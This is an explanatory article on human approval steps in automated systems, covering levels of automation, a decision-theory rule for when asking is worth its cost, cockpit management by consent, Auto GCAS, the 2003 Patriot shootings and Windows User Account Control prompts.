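# Human-in-the-loop approval in automated systems and why it often seems to make them less useful

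## What a human approval step is and what it costs

An approval step is a point at which an automated system must get permission from a person, or a stand-in for one, before it takes an action. For example, an assistant asked to answer a supplier's email drafts a reply, shows it to the user and sends it only after the user presses "Send". Engineers have built approval steps into aircraft cockpits, the Windows operating system, hospital software for ordering drugs, robotaxis and AI agents (AI models that carry out a task in many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line).

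The approval step is meant to stop a bad action before it happens. It also leaves some of the work with the person, who still has to read and answer every draft. If the drafts are nearly always fine, the person may start pressing "Send" without reading them, and then the step still takes time but prevents very little.

### In the loop and on the loop

Designers say a human is "in the loop" when a system cannot act or continue without a person's decision. The assistant that waits for "Send" is an example. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The assistant would work this way if it showed the reply for thirty seconds beside a "Cancel" button and then sent it.

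Researchers who study pilots and plant operators use "in the loop" more strictly. For Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, people are in the loop when they directly control the machine, as when driving a manual car in stop-and-go traffic. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count even accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop work, along with passive monitoring. So these researchers use "out of the loop" for an arrangement that software designers call "in the loop". The disagreement is about terminology, but the stricter usage points to a difficulty, because a person who only accepts or rejects has to judge a question without having done the work that led up to it.

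Approval steps also differ in what the system does while it waits. In synchronous confirmation, the system stops all work until the person answers, and the design assumes they will answer at once. An email assistant of this kind shows a dialog box and does nothing else until the person responds. In asynchronous approval, the request goes into a queue for the person to answer when able, and the system saves its place or does other work meanwhile. An email assistant of this kind puts the draft in a folder of messages awaiting approval and continues sorting the inbox. Both give the person the same control over what is sent, since no email leaves without permission. Either design may have a timeout, after which the request lapses and a default outcome applies.

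### Sheridan and Verplank's levels

The best-known scale for such arrangements comes from research on remotely controlled underwater machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed ten levels of automation. According to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they did so to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. Most readers know a condensed version of the scale, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reproduce in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The condensed version doesn't separately list what happens when the human doesn't respond, but each level's definition implies it.

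| Level | What the computer does | If the person does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
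| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action has already happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The action has already happened |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The action has already happened |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The action has already happened |

At level 5 of the scale, the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next level, 6, it acts unless the human vetoes. If the human is absent or distracted, no action goes ahead at level 5, while every action does at level 6. Level 6 also needs someone who is already paying attention. Johnson and colleagues point out that in the fuller original wording, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", which implies that the human is following the computer's activity all along.

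The original table's title limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", but later users often forgot this limit. A level describes one step of a task, not a whole product. The email assistant may search the inbox at level 10 and send at level 5, so calling it "a level 5 assistant" would leave out most of what it does.

Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form a ladder. Whoever compiles a list of options has much influence over the decision if the person has no other way to learn what the options are, even though listing options seems like a low level of automation. Similarly, a person asked to approve an assistant's draft cannot object to what it leaves out if the draft is all they see. Shneiderman (2020) objects to using a single scale. He separates the degree of automation from the degree of human control and argues that designers should seek a lot of both. If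 he is right, a badly designed approval step can give up much of the automation without adding much control, and a better one could add control without giving up as much automation.

### Why designers ask first

A help page that Sam B. wrote for Magical, a vendor of AI agents, sorts customers' tasks largely by how easily a mistake can be undone. If a mistake is recoverable, as in reordering supplies, the agent acts at once and a person reviews the log within hours or a day. If a wrong action would be hard to reverse or could affect someone's safety, a person approves it first. The page suggests reviewing after the fact only when catching a mistake within 24 hours would be soon enough, which it probably wouldn't be for an email with the wrong price.

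A system may also need to ask a person because an instruction is unclear, even when the action is harmless. "Answer the supplier" might mean accept the offer or haggle over it, and only the person who gave the instruction knows which.

A third motive is accountability. An organization may want a named person to have made the decision, whether or not that person is likely to notice an error. An essay on Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog about constitutional law, leaves open whether a human's presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic. This motive may help explain why organizations keep approval steps that catch few errors, since a signature records who approved a decision even if that person didn't read what they signed.

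Human oversight can also be a legal requirement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow it. The text of the article, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, includes the power to override or reverse an output and a "stop" button, which is closer to a human on the loop than to an approval step. Under the July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. For remote biometric identification, one of the Annex III uses, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), advises organizations to fit oversight to the level of risk, with lighter approaches where the risk is lower.

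### Four costs

Delay is the easiest drawback to see. Suppose a job that needs twenty minutes of computing starts at 6 p.m. and reaches a synchronous confirmation at 6:05, just after the person has gone home. If the person clicks "Yes" at 9 the next morning, the job ends at 9:15, having waited almost fifteen hours for an answer that took a second. With asynchronous approval, the action would still have waited until 9, but any work that didn't depend on it could have continued overnight.

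Approval requests also interrupt the person who has to answer them. The most useful field evidence on interruptions is in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007), for which Iqbal and Horvitz logged 2,267 hours of computer activity over two weeks from 27 people at Microsoft, including developers, researchers and managers. The software recorded each email or chat alert, each change of window, and when people returned to what they had been doing. People switched to the alerting program within 15 seconds, which counted as a response, after 41% of email alerts and 71% of chat alerts.

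Iqbal and Horvitz found that people took an average of nine and a half minutes to return to any of the programs they had left after an email alert, and eight minutes after a chat alert. Some of that time went to other messages, which people opened and wrote at several times their usual rate once they were in their email. Getting back to the point where they had stopped working took another sixteen and a half minutes after an email alert with an immediate response, and another eleven after a chat alert. After 27% of alerts, people spent more than two hours away from the window they had just been using. In interviews, they said they felt in control of when they switched, but the researchers found them largely unaware of how much time they spent away.

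These averages are likely too high for a simple approval prompt. They come from email and chat alerts, and an inbox is full of other things to do, unlike a box with two buttons. The averages might be closer for a request that makes someone read an unfamiliar piece of work before answering. The standard deviation for the sixteen and a half minutes is also over 27 minutes, so a minority of very long absences pulls the mean up, and the typical return was probably quicker. The study had no comparison group without alerts, and everyone interviewed admitted to checking email unprompted.

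Iqbal and Horvitz also found that people returned sooner to windows that remained mostly visible than to windows hidden behind others. When people answered an alert immediately, they often rushed to finish a paragraph first. An approval request that covers the whole screen and requires an immediate answer hides the work they need to return to and leaves them no time to reach a stopping point.

The third drawback is that reviewers make mistakes. They may refuse a good action, which wastes it, or approve a harmful one, in which case the step has prevented nothing. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions put to a reviewer that the reviewer stops. It tends to fall with approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many requests that are nearly all harmless. A related weakness is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The AI Act obliges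 providers to make overseers aware of this bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does too little about design and context, which also cause it. That seems right for approval prompts, because making reviewers aware of the bias does not reduce the number of prompts they face.

Finally, approval can lead to restarts, in which the system repeats a task from the beginning or from an earlier step. A request for approval may time out overnight, and the system then loses its progress if it has no saved state (a stored record of how far it had got). A reviewer may also find at the end that an early step was wrong and that everything built on it must be redone, so the timing of checks matters in a long task. Restarting is also risky unless the actions are idempotent, meaning that running them twice has the same effect as running them once. Filing a message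 in a folder is idempotent, but sending one is not, so a careless restart could send a supplier the same reply twice.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Decision theory can help structure the question of whether an approval step is worth its drawbacks. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, applies it to an assistant much like the one above. The paper describes his program LookOut, which ran on top of the email program Outlook. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something because of it. The estimate came from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut then either opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted that, or did nothing.

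Call the probability that the user wants the action p. Horvitz gives every outcome a utility, a number between zero and one for how good it is, and weights the outcomes by their probabilities:

value of acting = p × (utility of acting when wanted) + (1 − p) × (utility of acting when unwanted)

The value of doing nothing has the same form, with its own two utilities. Both values are straight lines when plotted against p, and they cross at a threshold. The system should act if p is above the threshold and otherwise leave the user alone. The threshold is H / (H + V), where H is how much worse an unwanted action is than doing nothing, and V is how much better a wanted one is. The system therefore needs to be nearly certain that an action is wanted if it would do great damage when unwanted.

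Asking adds a third line to the graph. It is usually flatter than the line for acting, because a needless question does less harm than a needless action, and a question before a welcome action is a small nuisance. Horvitz's graph has no numbers, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

| | User wants the action | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.60 |
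| Do nothing | 0.30 | 0.80 |

With these utilities, the assistant should do nothing while p is below about 0.27, ask between 0.27 and 0.80, and act above 0.80. If the user is concentrating on other work, so that any question lowers utility by a further 0.2, the two values for asking fall to 0.65 and 0.40. All three lines then meet at 0.53, and asking is never better than both alternatives. The assistant should do nothing below 0.53 and act above it.

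LookOut allowed for this. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with longer messages before accepting help, so the program waited longer before offering it. If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on p and then withdrew. Timing out did little harm, because the default was to do nothing and the user could still open the calendar by hand. Users could also set the two thresholds.

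### A rule for approval steps

Horvitz's account has no separate term for a wrong answer from the user. That hardly matters for LookOut, because the question is what the user wants, and the user is the authority on that. In an approval step, the question is often whether an action is safe, and the person may not know or may not check. Adding a catch rate to the account gives a simple rule.

Let q be the chance that a proposed action is harmful and L the loss if it goes through. Let c be the catch rate, A the cost of asking (the waiting and the interruption included), f the chance that the reviewer refuses a good action, and B the value of a good action. If the system simply acts, the expected value is

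(1 − q)·B − q·L

If it asks first, some good actions fall to mistaken refusals, some harmful ones get past the reviewer, and every request costs A:

(1 − q)·(1 − f)·B − q·(1 − c)·L − A

Subtracting the first from the second leaves the gain from asking, which is positive when

q·c·L > A + (1 − q)·f·B

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the burden of asking and the good actions lost when the reviewer mistakenly refuses them.

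A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the catch rate, c. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful (q = 0.001), a harmful action takes 10,000 minutes (about four working weeks) to put right, a question takes one minute, and the reviewer never refuses a good action (f = 0). Acting without asking then loses an expected 10 minutes per action. A reviewer who catches nine harmful actions in ten (c = 0.9) saves 9 of those minutes for each one-minute question. At c = 0.05, the reviewer saves only half a minute, less than the question takes. Asking saves time on average only if c is above 0.1.

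The other terms can move the break-even point a long way. If the reviewer wrongly refuses one good action in fifty, and a good action is worth half an hour, refusals add 0.6 minutes to the time lost per request and the break-even rate rises to 0.16. The time lost by asking matters more. A reviewer can save at most the 10 minutes at stake, so if each question interrupted someone's work for 15 minutes, asking would lose time even with a perfect reviewer. Iqbal and Horvitz recorded a longer average interruption, though the interruptions they studied came from email and chat.

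The rule treats c as a fixed number, but it varies in practice. If approval fatigue is real, every additional harmless request lowers the catch rate for all the others, so a prompt can do damage even when it seems to take little effort to answer. An organization also cannot infer c from its approval rate, the share of requests that people approve. In the example, the reviewer with a catch rate of 0.9 approves 99.91% of requests and the one with 0.05 approves 99.995%. Both appear to be rubber-stamping requests, although only the second is. To measure c, an organization has to count the harmful requests and how many of them the reviewer stopped. Researchers have made such counts for the permission prompts of AI coding agents.

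Raising q is often easier than raising c. Suppose the system can identify the riskiest tenth of its actions, and all the harmful ones fall within that tenth. If it asks only about that tenth, q rises to 0.01 and the break-even catch rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01. Even the inattentive reviewer, whose catch rate is still 0.05, now saves an average of five minutes with each one-minute answer, and has a tenth as many questions to answer.

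## Cockpit automation: asking the pilot first or letting the pilot veto

An airliner's flight management computer can fly most of a route from data that the pilots enter before takeoff. Aviation researchers, including Charles Billings of NASA, distinguished two ways for pilots to supervise it. Under management by consent, the automation proposes its next step and waits for a pilot to approve it. Under management by exception, it carries out each step unless a pilot stops it. These roughly match levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

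### One aircraft, both schemes

The Airbus A320 needs a pilot's consent to start its descent. The computer calculates where the aircraft should leave its cruising altitude to arrive at the airport at the right height, but the aircraft stays level until a pilot selects a lower altitude and pushes a knob. Billings knew of no earlier case of management by consent in aircraft automation. A short delay does little harm, since an aircraft that starts down a minute late can usually make up for it with a steeper descent.

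Once the pilots have entered a route and told the autopilot to follow it, the A320 turns at each waypoint (a set position along the route) without waiting for approval. The map display shows the turn in advance, so a pilot who objects can select another heading. If air traffic control changes the route, the pilots have to update the stored one, or the aircraft will keep following the old one.

Billings thought consent could keep pilots involved and aware of what the automation was about to do. He also warned that consent had to be informed, and that researchers did not yet know how to keep it from becoming perfunctory. He thought making pilots press a button merely to prove they were paying attention would not help, because they would resent it and find ways around it.

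### What pilots prefer

Olson and Sarter (2000), in *Automation Management Strategies*, surveyed 206 airline pilots about consent (the automation asks first), exception (it acts unless the pilot vetoes) and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often because it gave them control. They leaned more toward exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical.

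The automation had at some time surprised 78.2% of the pilots surveyed. Substantial numbers said that overriding it was too easy, too difficult or both. Pilots could answer "both" because there is more than one way to override a flight computer. A pilot can switch off the autopilot in a moment, but must then do by hand everything it was doing. To correct one wrong item and keep the rest, the pilot must retype instructions. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, reports from earlier survey work with Sarter that more than three quarters of pilots' problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control.

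### Why pilots approve changes they would not want

Pilots who prefer to be asked may still answer badly. To test how well they answer, Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents. During each descent, the pilots received a series of clearances (air traffic control's instructions on where, how high and how fast to fly) and had to decide whether to allow the automation's proposed responses. Each descent contained a different conflict, and the experimenters varied the time pressure and the design of the display.

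Some conflicts came from the clearance itself. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, give the example of an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. A clearance could also break some other restriction on the flight. In the remaining conflicts, the clearance was acceptable, but the automation did less than the pilot expected, did more, or did the task in an unwanted way.

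Pilots often missed the conflict and let the change go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the clearance, and were most likely to miss the fault when the automation did more than they expected.

Suppose a 757 crew has programmed a descent with several altitude limits, and the controller moves the flight to a parallel runway. The pilot selects the new runway in the computer, checks that it is the right one and confirms. The computer then also deletes the altitude limits. Olson explains that the designers assumed a new runway would often mean landing in the opposite direction, which would require a new descent plan. But when the new runway is parallel, the controller still expects the aircraft to keep to the old limits. The pilot has checked the runway and has no particular reason to check whether the limits are still there.

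Pilots can value consent and still give it wrongly. Olson and Sarter attribute these mistakes to poor feedback from the automation and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. According to Olson, pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments. They check particular readings to confirm what they expect, so they may miss an unexpected side effect that those readings don't show.

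Pilots can also miss an error when the information they need is displayed. Olson cites a simulator study from his doctoral research in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the relevant computer page still missed the error. The page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Some pilots also failed to notice that the "descent" was to a higher altitude, more often when an automated system loaded the clearance into the flight computer for them. When the aircraft began to climb, some tried to diagnose a faulty autopilot.

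In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots' high trust in air traffic control was associated with poorer detection, and so was low trust in the automation. The first result makes sense because people check an instruction less carefully when they trust whoever sent it. The second suggests that making reviewers more suspicious of the machine may not improve approvals. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation had a poorer idea of what it would normally do, but this is only a guess.

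The experiment may overstate the pilots' performance, because every descent contained a conflict. On real flights, most clearances are fine, so a pilot has less reason to expect trouble and may check less carefully. On the other hand, pilots may take more care on real flights than in a simulator, because real mistakes can kill people.

Many airlines have one pilot confirm what the other enters, but Olson reports that this second approval catches relatively few errors because both pilots have much the same understanding of the situation. He is more hopeful about displays that draw attention to what has changed and show the vertical path graphically instead of as a list of numbers. But he also cites research in which automation improved pilots' grasp of the overall route by relieving them of detailed control.

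### When a veto comes too late

Management by exception saves the pilot from answering questions, but it depends on someone noticing a problem in time. Air traffic control researchers ran into this difficulty when they considered letting aircraft choose their own paths more freely, with controllers stepping in only for exceptions. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, put controllers, pilots and dispatchers through scenarios under these rules. A controller who steps in early has little evidence of a problem and may disrupt a flight for nothing, but waiting for better evidence may leave too little time to act.

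A veto also has to work when someone uses it. In April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300-600 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot trimmed the aircraft to climb while the pilots pushed the nose down to land. According to Olson, the pilots didn't work out what the autopilot was doing, and its design at the time did not let them override it by pushing against the stick. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

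### A fighter that does not ask

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over in situations where the pilot may be unable to object or consent. A hard turn, for example, can drain blood from the pilot's brain and cause unconsciousness within seconds. A disoriented pilot may be awake but believe that a diving aircraft is flying level.

Auto GCAS continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to reach the point where it could no longer avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his instructor, flying another F-16, radioed him to recover. The student could not respond, and Auto GCAS pulled his aircraft out of its dive.

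Auto GCAS waits to pull up until after an alert pilot would normally have done so. Pulling up earlier would be simpler and leave more room to spare, but fighter pilots fly low and dive toward the ground on purpose. A system that kept interrupting them would be a nuisance and sometimes a danger, and they might switch it off. The designers therefore ranked their aims: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. If the pilot still hasn't pulled up when the system is due to act, that is good evidence that the pilot needs help. In Horvitz's terms, the delay lets p, the probability that the pilot wants the action, rise close to one before the system acts.

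Symbols on the head-up display close in on each other as the pull-up approaches, and the pilot can still veto it with a switch on the control stick. According to Defence Blog, which also notes the override, the system needs no action from the pilot to work. A pilot who does nothing is therefore rescued, whereas an approval step would require the pilot to act first.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes nearly three decades of research behind the system, which the company developed with NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). Air Combat Command, the Air Force's main fighter command, reports that testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. The Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the highest official count, 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September of that year. An earlier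 AFRL count was 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020.

Twelve pilots is a small number for a fleet of more than 600 aircraft over several years, but these accidents are rare and usually fatal. According to AFRL, 75% of F-16 fatalities happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and the system could prevent 98% of those. The second figure is the developer's own estimate. One such accident in 2001 killed the test pilot Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer, according to Air Force Reserve Command. Their jet did not have the system, and the commander of George's old squadron said it could have saved them. In December 2026, the Israeli newspaper Maariv reported that Israel's defense ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit the system to the country's F-16s.

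### The Patriot shootings

Speed alone does not justify leaving people out of a decision. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot, a ground-based American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two friendly aircraft. It shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

Patriot operators could run the system in a mode that needed their permission to fire or in one that fired unless they stopped it. The choice of mode mattered less than it might seem. Britain's Ministry of Defence (2004), in its summary of the inquiry into the Tornado's loss, found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not reply to the electronic signal used to check whether an aircraft is friendly. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, believed that the missile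 was coming straight at them and fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed.

The official American review, *Patriot System Performance* (2005), came from the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon. The board found that the electronic identification system had worked very poorly. Patriot batteries also received too little information from other radars and aircraft, so a crew might have to judge a target largely from its own screen. The board described the operating procedures as largely automatic and said the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

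Those procedures suited a heavy missile attack, in which hesitation could be fatal. In Iraq, however, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles among about 41,000 friendly flights. They engaged all nine missiles, and the board judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. The two shootings amounted to about one in 20,000 flights, but with so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even very rare mistakes were likely to kill someone. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

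A minute was enough time for the Patriot crew to press a button but not to identify the Tornado, because they mostly lacked the information that would have corrected the system. Auto GCAS leaves even less time, but its decision is easier because the ground does not move, the aircraft can measure its own speed and direction, and an unnecessary pull-up usually does little damage. A Patriot crew has to infer who is flying toward them and cannot undo a mistaken hit.

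Whether there is time to ask therefore depends on how long a person needs to get information the machine lacks, and on what happens meanwhile. It is safe to wait for a while in an A320 at cruise or a driverless car that has stopped somewhere safe, but not in an F-16 diving at the ground, whose pilot may also have nothing to add. A stricter requirement for permission would not have given the Patriot crews the extra time and better information they needed.

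## Windows Vista's administrator prompts

Microsoft released Windows Vista to the public in January 2007 with a feature called User Account Control (UAC), which made programs get the user's permission before changing the system. Users had more time to decide than a Patriot crew, since a home computer can nearly always wait for an answer, but there were too many prompts and most explained too little.

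### Why programs needed permission

Windows has two main kinds of account. An administrator can change anything on the computer, while a standard user can change little beyond their own files and settings. Every computer needs an administrator, and Windows gave the first account that role by default, so many people never used any other kind. In *User Account Control*, published in October 2008, Ben Fathi, then the Microsoft vice president in charge of the core of Windows, reported from company data that 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator rights.

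Before Vista, any program an administrator opened also had administrator rights. *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* (Russinovich, 2009) explains that developers came to depend on those rights, often without meaning to. For example, a program might store one user's preferences in a part of the system shared by all users. Such programs failed in standard accounts, which gave people another reason to remain administrators. Windows XP required administrator rights even to view the time zone setting. Malware that an administrator opened had the same rights, so it could take over the whole machine.

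Vista gave administrators two security tokens, which are records of what a user's programs may do. Programs ran with the weaker token, which was the same as a standard user's. When an administrator tried to install software, turn off the firewall or open the device manager, Windows held the action until they approved it in a prompt. A standard user had to enter an administrator's password instead, so a parent could decide what a child installed.

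The screen dimmed because Windows had switched to what Microsoft calls the secure desktop, a separate screen that showed the prompt over a gray picture of the user's work. Ordinary programs cannot draw on this screen. Without it, malware could cover its own name in the prompt with a trusted company's, or otherwise trick the user into clicking "yes". Few mass-market products have used synchronous confirmation so plainly, since the user could do nothing else until they answered, even if the request had nothing to do with the document they were writing.

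### How often people saw the prompts, and what they answered

According to Fathi, people saw at least one prompt in 50% of sessions in Vista's first months. A session lasted from logging on to logging off, up to 24 hours. With Service Pack 1, Vista's first major update, the share was 33%. The number of different programs causing prompts fell 78%, from an initial 775,312 (counting an installer and the program it installed separately) to 168,149 programs and tasks by August 2008.

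Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% in Service Pack 1. Fathi worried that they were answering out of habit, but the approval rate alone doesn't show whether they were. Users also approve AI coding agents' permission prompts at high rates, and doctors override many of the drug alerts they see.

A Microsoft laboratory study gives better evidence that people were approving prompts without understanding them. Only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a Vista prompt, and some did not remember seeing one at all. Those who forgot so soon had probably not thought hard about their answer.

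Even a user who read the prompt carefully could approve a malicious program. If a program had no digital signature to identify its publisher, the prompt showed only its file name. Russinovich describes how malware already on the computer could wait for the user to open an unsigned installer called Setup.exe and swap in a malicious file with the same name. The prompt would then show the name the user expected. The prompt also didn't list the additional code files that a program would load with administrator rights, and malware could sometimes replace those instead. Similarly, a 757 pilot who checks a new runway can miss that the altitude limits have been deleted.

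### Annoying users on purpose

Many users saw the prompts as an obstacle. One complained to Microsoft about being asked "if I want to do what I just told the computer to do." This objection is fair when the user started the action, because the prompt mostly repeats a decision the user has already made. It is weaker when a program requests administrator rights unexpectedly, but Vista used much the same prompt in both cases. Some downloads in Internet Explorer produced two warnings in a row, one from the browser and one from User Account Control (UAC).

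CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008) reports that David Cross, a Microsoft manager who had worked on UAC, told a security conference in April 2008 that the company had put UAC into Vista "to annoy users", and added that he was serious. He said Microsoft needed "a heavy hammer" to get people to stop running as administrators and software makers to stop demanding administrator rights. On this account, irritated customers would complain to a program's developer, who would then fix it.

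Russinovich is gentler but also says that security was not the prompts' primary purpose. If people had to switch accounts for every administrative task, he argues, most would switch to the administrator account once and stay there. Developers would then have no reason to change their software. A prompt let people keep working with standard rights and raise them briefly when needed.

Fathi's figures partly support this. The number of programs causing prompts fell steeply. Windows components accounted for 17 of the 50 most frequent prompts in the original Vista and 29 in Service Pack 1. Fathi attributes the increase to other companies' work to reduce their own prompts.

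But the 78% fall probably overstates what the annoyance achieved. People install less software as a computer gets older, as Fathi acknowledges, so some prompts would have disappeared anyway. He does not make clear whether the two counts cover equally long periods. Developers also had a simpler reason to fix their programs, which did not work for customers with standard accounts.

Microsoft also made some old programs work without prompts, which is better for users than learning to answer prompts faster. When some programs tried to write to shared parts of the system, Vista sent the data to a private area instead. Before Vista's release, Microsoft's *Reducing elevation prompts in RC1* described compatibility fixes for a popular webcam program and Microsoft's own Messenger updater, both of which had requested administrator rights at every logon. The fixes let them run with standard rights.

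The pressure on developers probably worked, although these numbers don't show how much. The rule for approval steps in the first section leaves out this benefit. Even if users catch nothing, prompts may be worthwhile if they lead developers to write programs that need fewer rights, because later malware then has less to exploit. In the meantime, users have to deal with the prompts. About 40% of all prompts came from Windows itself, so there was no outside developer to pressure in those cases.

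The two purposes also conflict. The prompts have to irritate many people often to put pressure on developers, but they can stop malware only if they are rare enough that people still read them.

### How repeated warnings lose attention

Psychologists use the term "habituation" for the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, observed it by repeatedly showing security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with later showings. This suggests that people may take in less of a familiar warning to begin with, rather than simply reading it and deciding to ignore it.

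The researchers also tested "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance each time they are shown, and found that attention to these declined less. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to follow people over a five-day working week. Attention declined over the week but recovered at least partly between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps became less likely to heed warnings about the permissions the apps requested, but changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline.

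Vista's prompts were well suited to producing habituation because they looked much alike, appeared in half of all sessions at first, and rarely had any visible bad result when users approved them. The partial recovery between days suggests that making prompts rarer would reduce habituation, as well as giving people fewer to answer.

People do not ignore every warning, however. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded more than 25 million security warnings shown during ordinary browsing in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing (sites that imitate others to steal passwords), and about a quarter of Chrome's.

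The results were very different for warnings about security certificates, which browsers use to check that a site is what it claims to be. Firefox users continued past about a third of these warnings, and Chrome users past 70.2%. Firefox required more steps to continue. It also remembered by default that a user had accepted a site, whereas Chrome could show the same warning again on the next visit. The browsers also have different users, so design may not explain the whole gap, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to human nature alone.

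Continuing past a certificate warning is often reasonable, since harmless but badly configured sites trigger many of these warnings. Malware warnings are more often right. People may have been responding partly to how reliable each kind of warning had been. If so, the way to fix a prompt that everyone approves is to stop showing it when nothing is wrong.

Microsoft's own tests also suggest that the design of the prompts matters. For Windows 7, it tested new prompts that showed where a file came from and highlighted publishers whose identity Windows had verified. With these, 83% of participants could say specifically why the prompt had appeared, compared with 13% for Vista's prompts. But participants had not yet seen the new prompts hundreds of times, and Microsoft tested whether they could explain a prompt, not whether they would refuse a harmful program.

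### Fewer prompts in Windows 7

Vista had in effect offered a choice between all the prompts and none. Windows 7, released in 2009, had four levels, which Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* sets out:

| Level | Prompt when other companies' programs seek administrator rights | Prompt when the user changes Windows settings | Screen dims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always notify | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Default | Yes | No | Yes |
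| Default without dimming | Yes | No | No |
| Never notify | No | No | No prompts |

Microsoft reduced the prompts in two ways. It changed some tasks, such as installing optional updates, so that they no longer needed administrator rights. It also let most of Windows' own programs receive those rights without a prompt. To qualify, a program had to have the digital signature reserved for code that ships with Windows and be in a folder that standard users cannot modify. Microsoft excluded the command prompt from this second change because developers could have used it to run their own scripts with administrator rights.

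Users had long asked to add programs of their choice to the silent list. Russinovich acknowledges their frustration but says that developers would have made their installers add the programs automatically. Since an installer usually gets administrator rights once, that single approval would have silenced the program's later prompts and removed the pressure on its developer to fix it. Microsoft accepted that prompts for other companies' software would continue to annoy users.

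Microsoft tested the new default on ordinary users, giving it to half of them and setting the other half to "Always notify". In *Update on UAC*, Jon DeVaan (2009), a senior Windows executive, reports that people found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. That happened in 1 in 6.7 sessions under "Always notify" and 1 in 24 under the new default. DeVaan also reports no meaningful difference between the groups in how often malware got onto their computers.

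The finding on irritation is more persuasive than the one on malware. DeVaan doesn't give the group sizes, and the malware count included only infections that Microsoft's Defender program found and cleaned. Both settings also required approval before a new program from outside Windows could get administrator rights. The extra prompts under "Always notify" mostly concerned Windows' own settings, so they were unlikely to keep malware off the computer. They might have limited what malware did afterward, but the trial did not measure that.

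### The setting that could turn itself off

The blogger Long Zheng saw a weakness in the Windows 7 beta. UAC's settings page was part of Windows, so changing the settings caused no prompt. TechRadar's *Blogger digs up Windows 7 security hole* describes his concern that an attacker could turn UAC off without the user's knowledge. A malicious program could do this by imitating the user's keystrokes, and after that no program would need approval.

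DeVaan replied that this was not a vulnerability because the malware would already have to be running, and nobody had shown a way to get it onto the computer without the user's consent. He added that UAC was "not a security boundary", a term for a barrier that Microsoft promises malware cannot cross. According to Russinovich, Microsoft had wanted to build such a barrier early in Vista's development but gave up because it would have made Windows too hard to use and broken too many programs.

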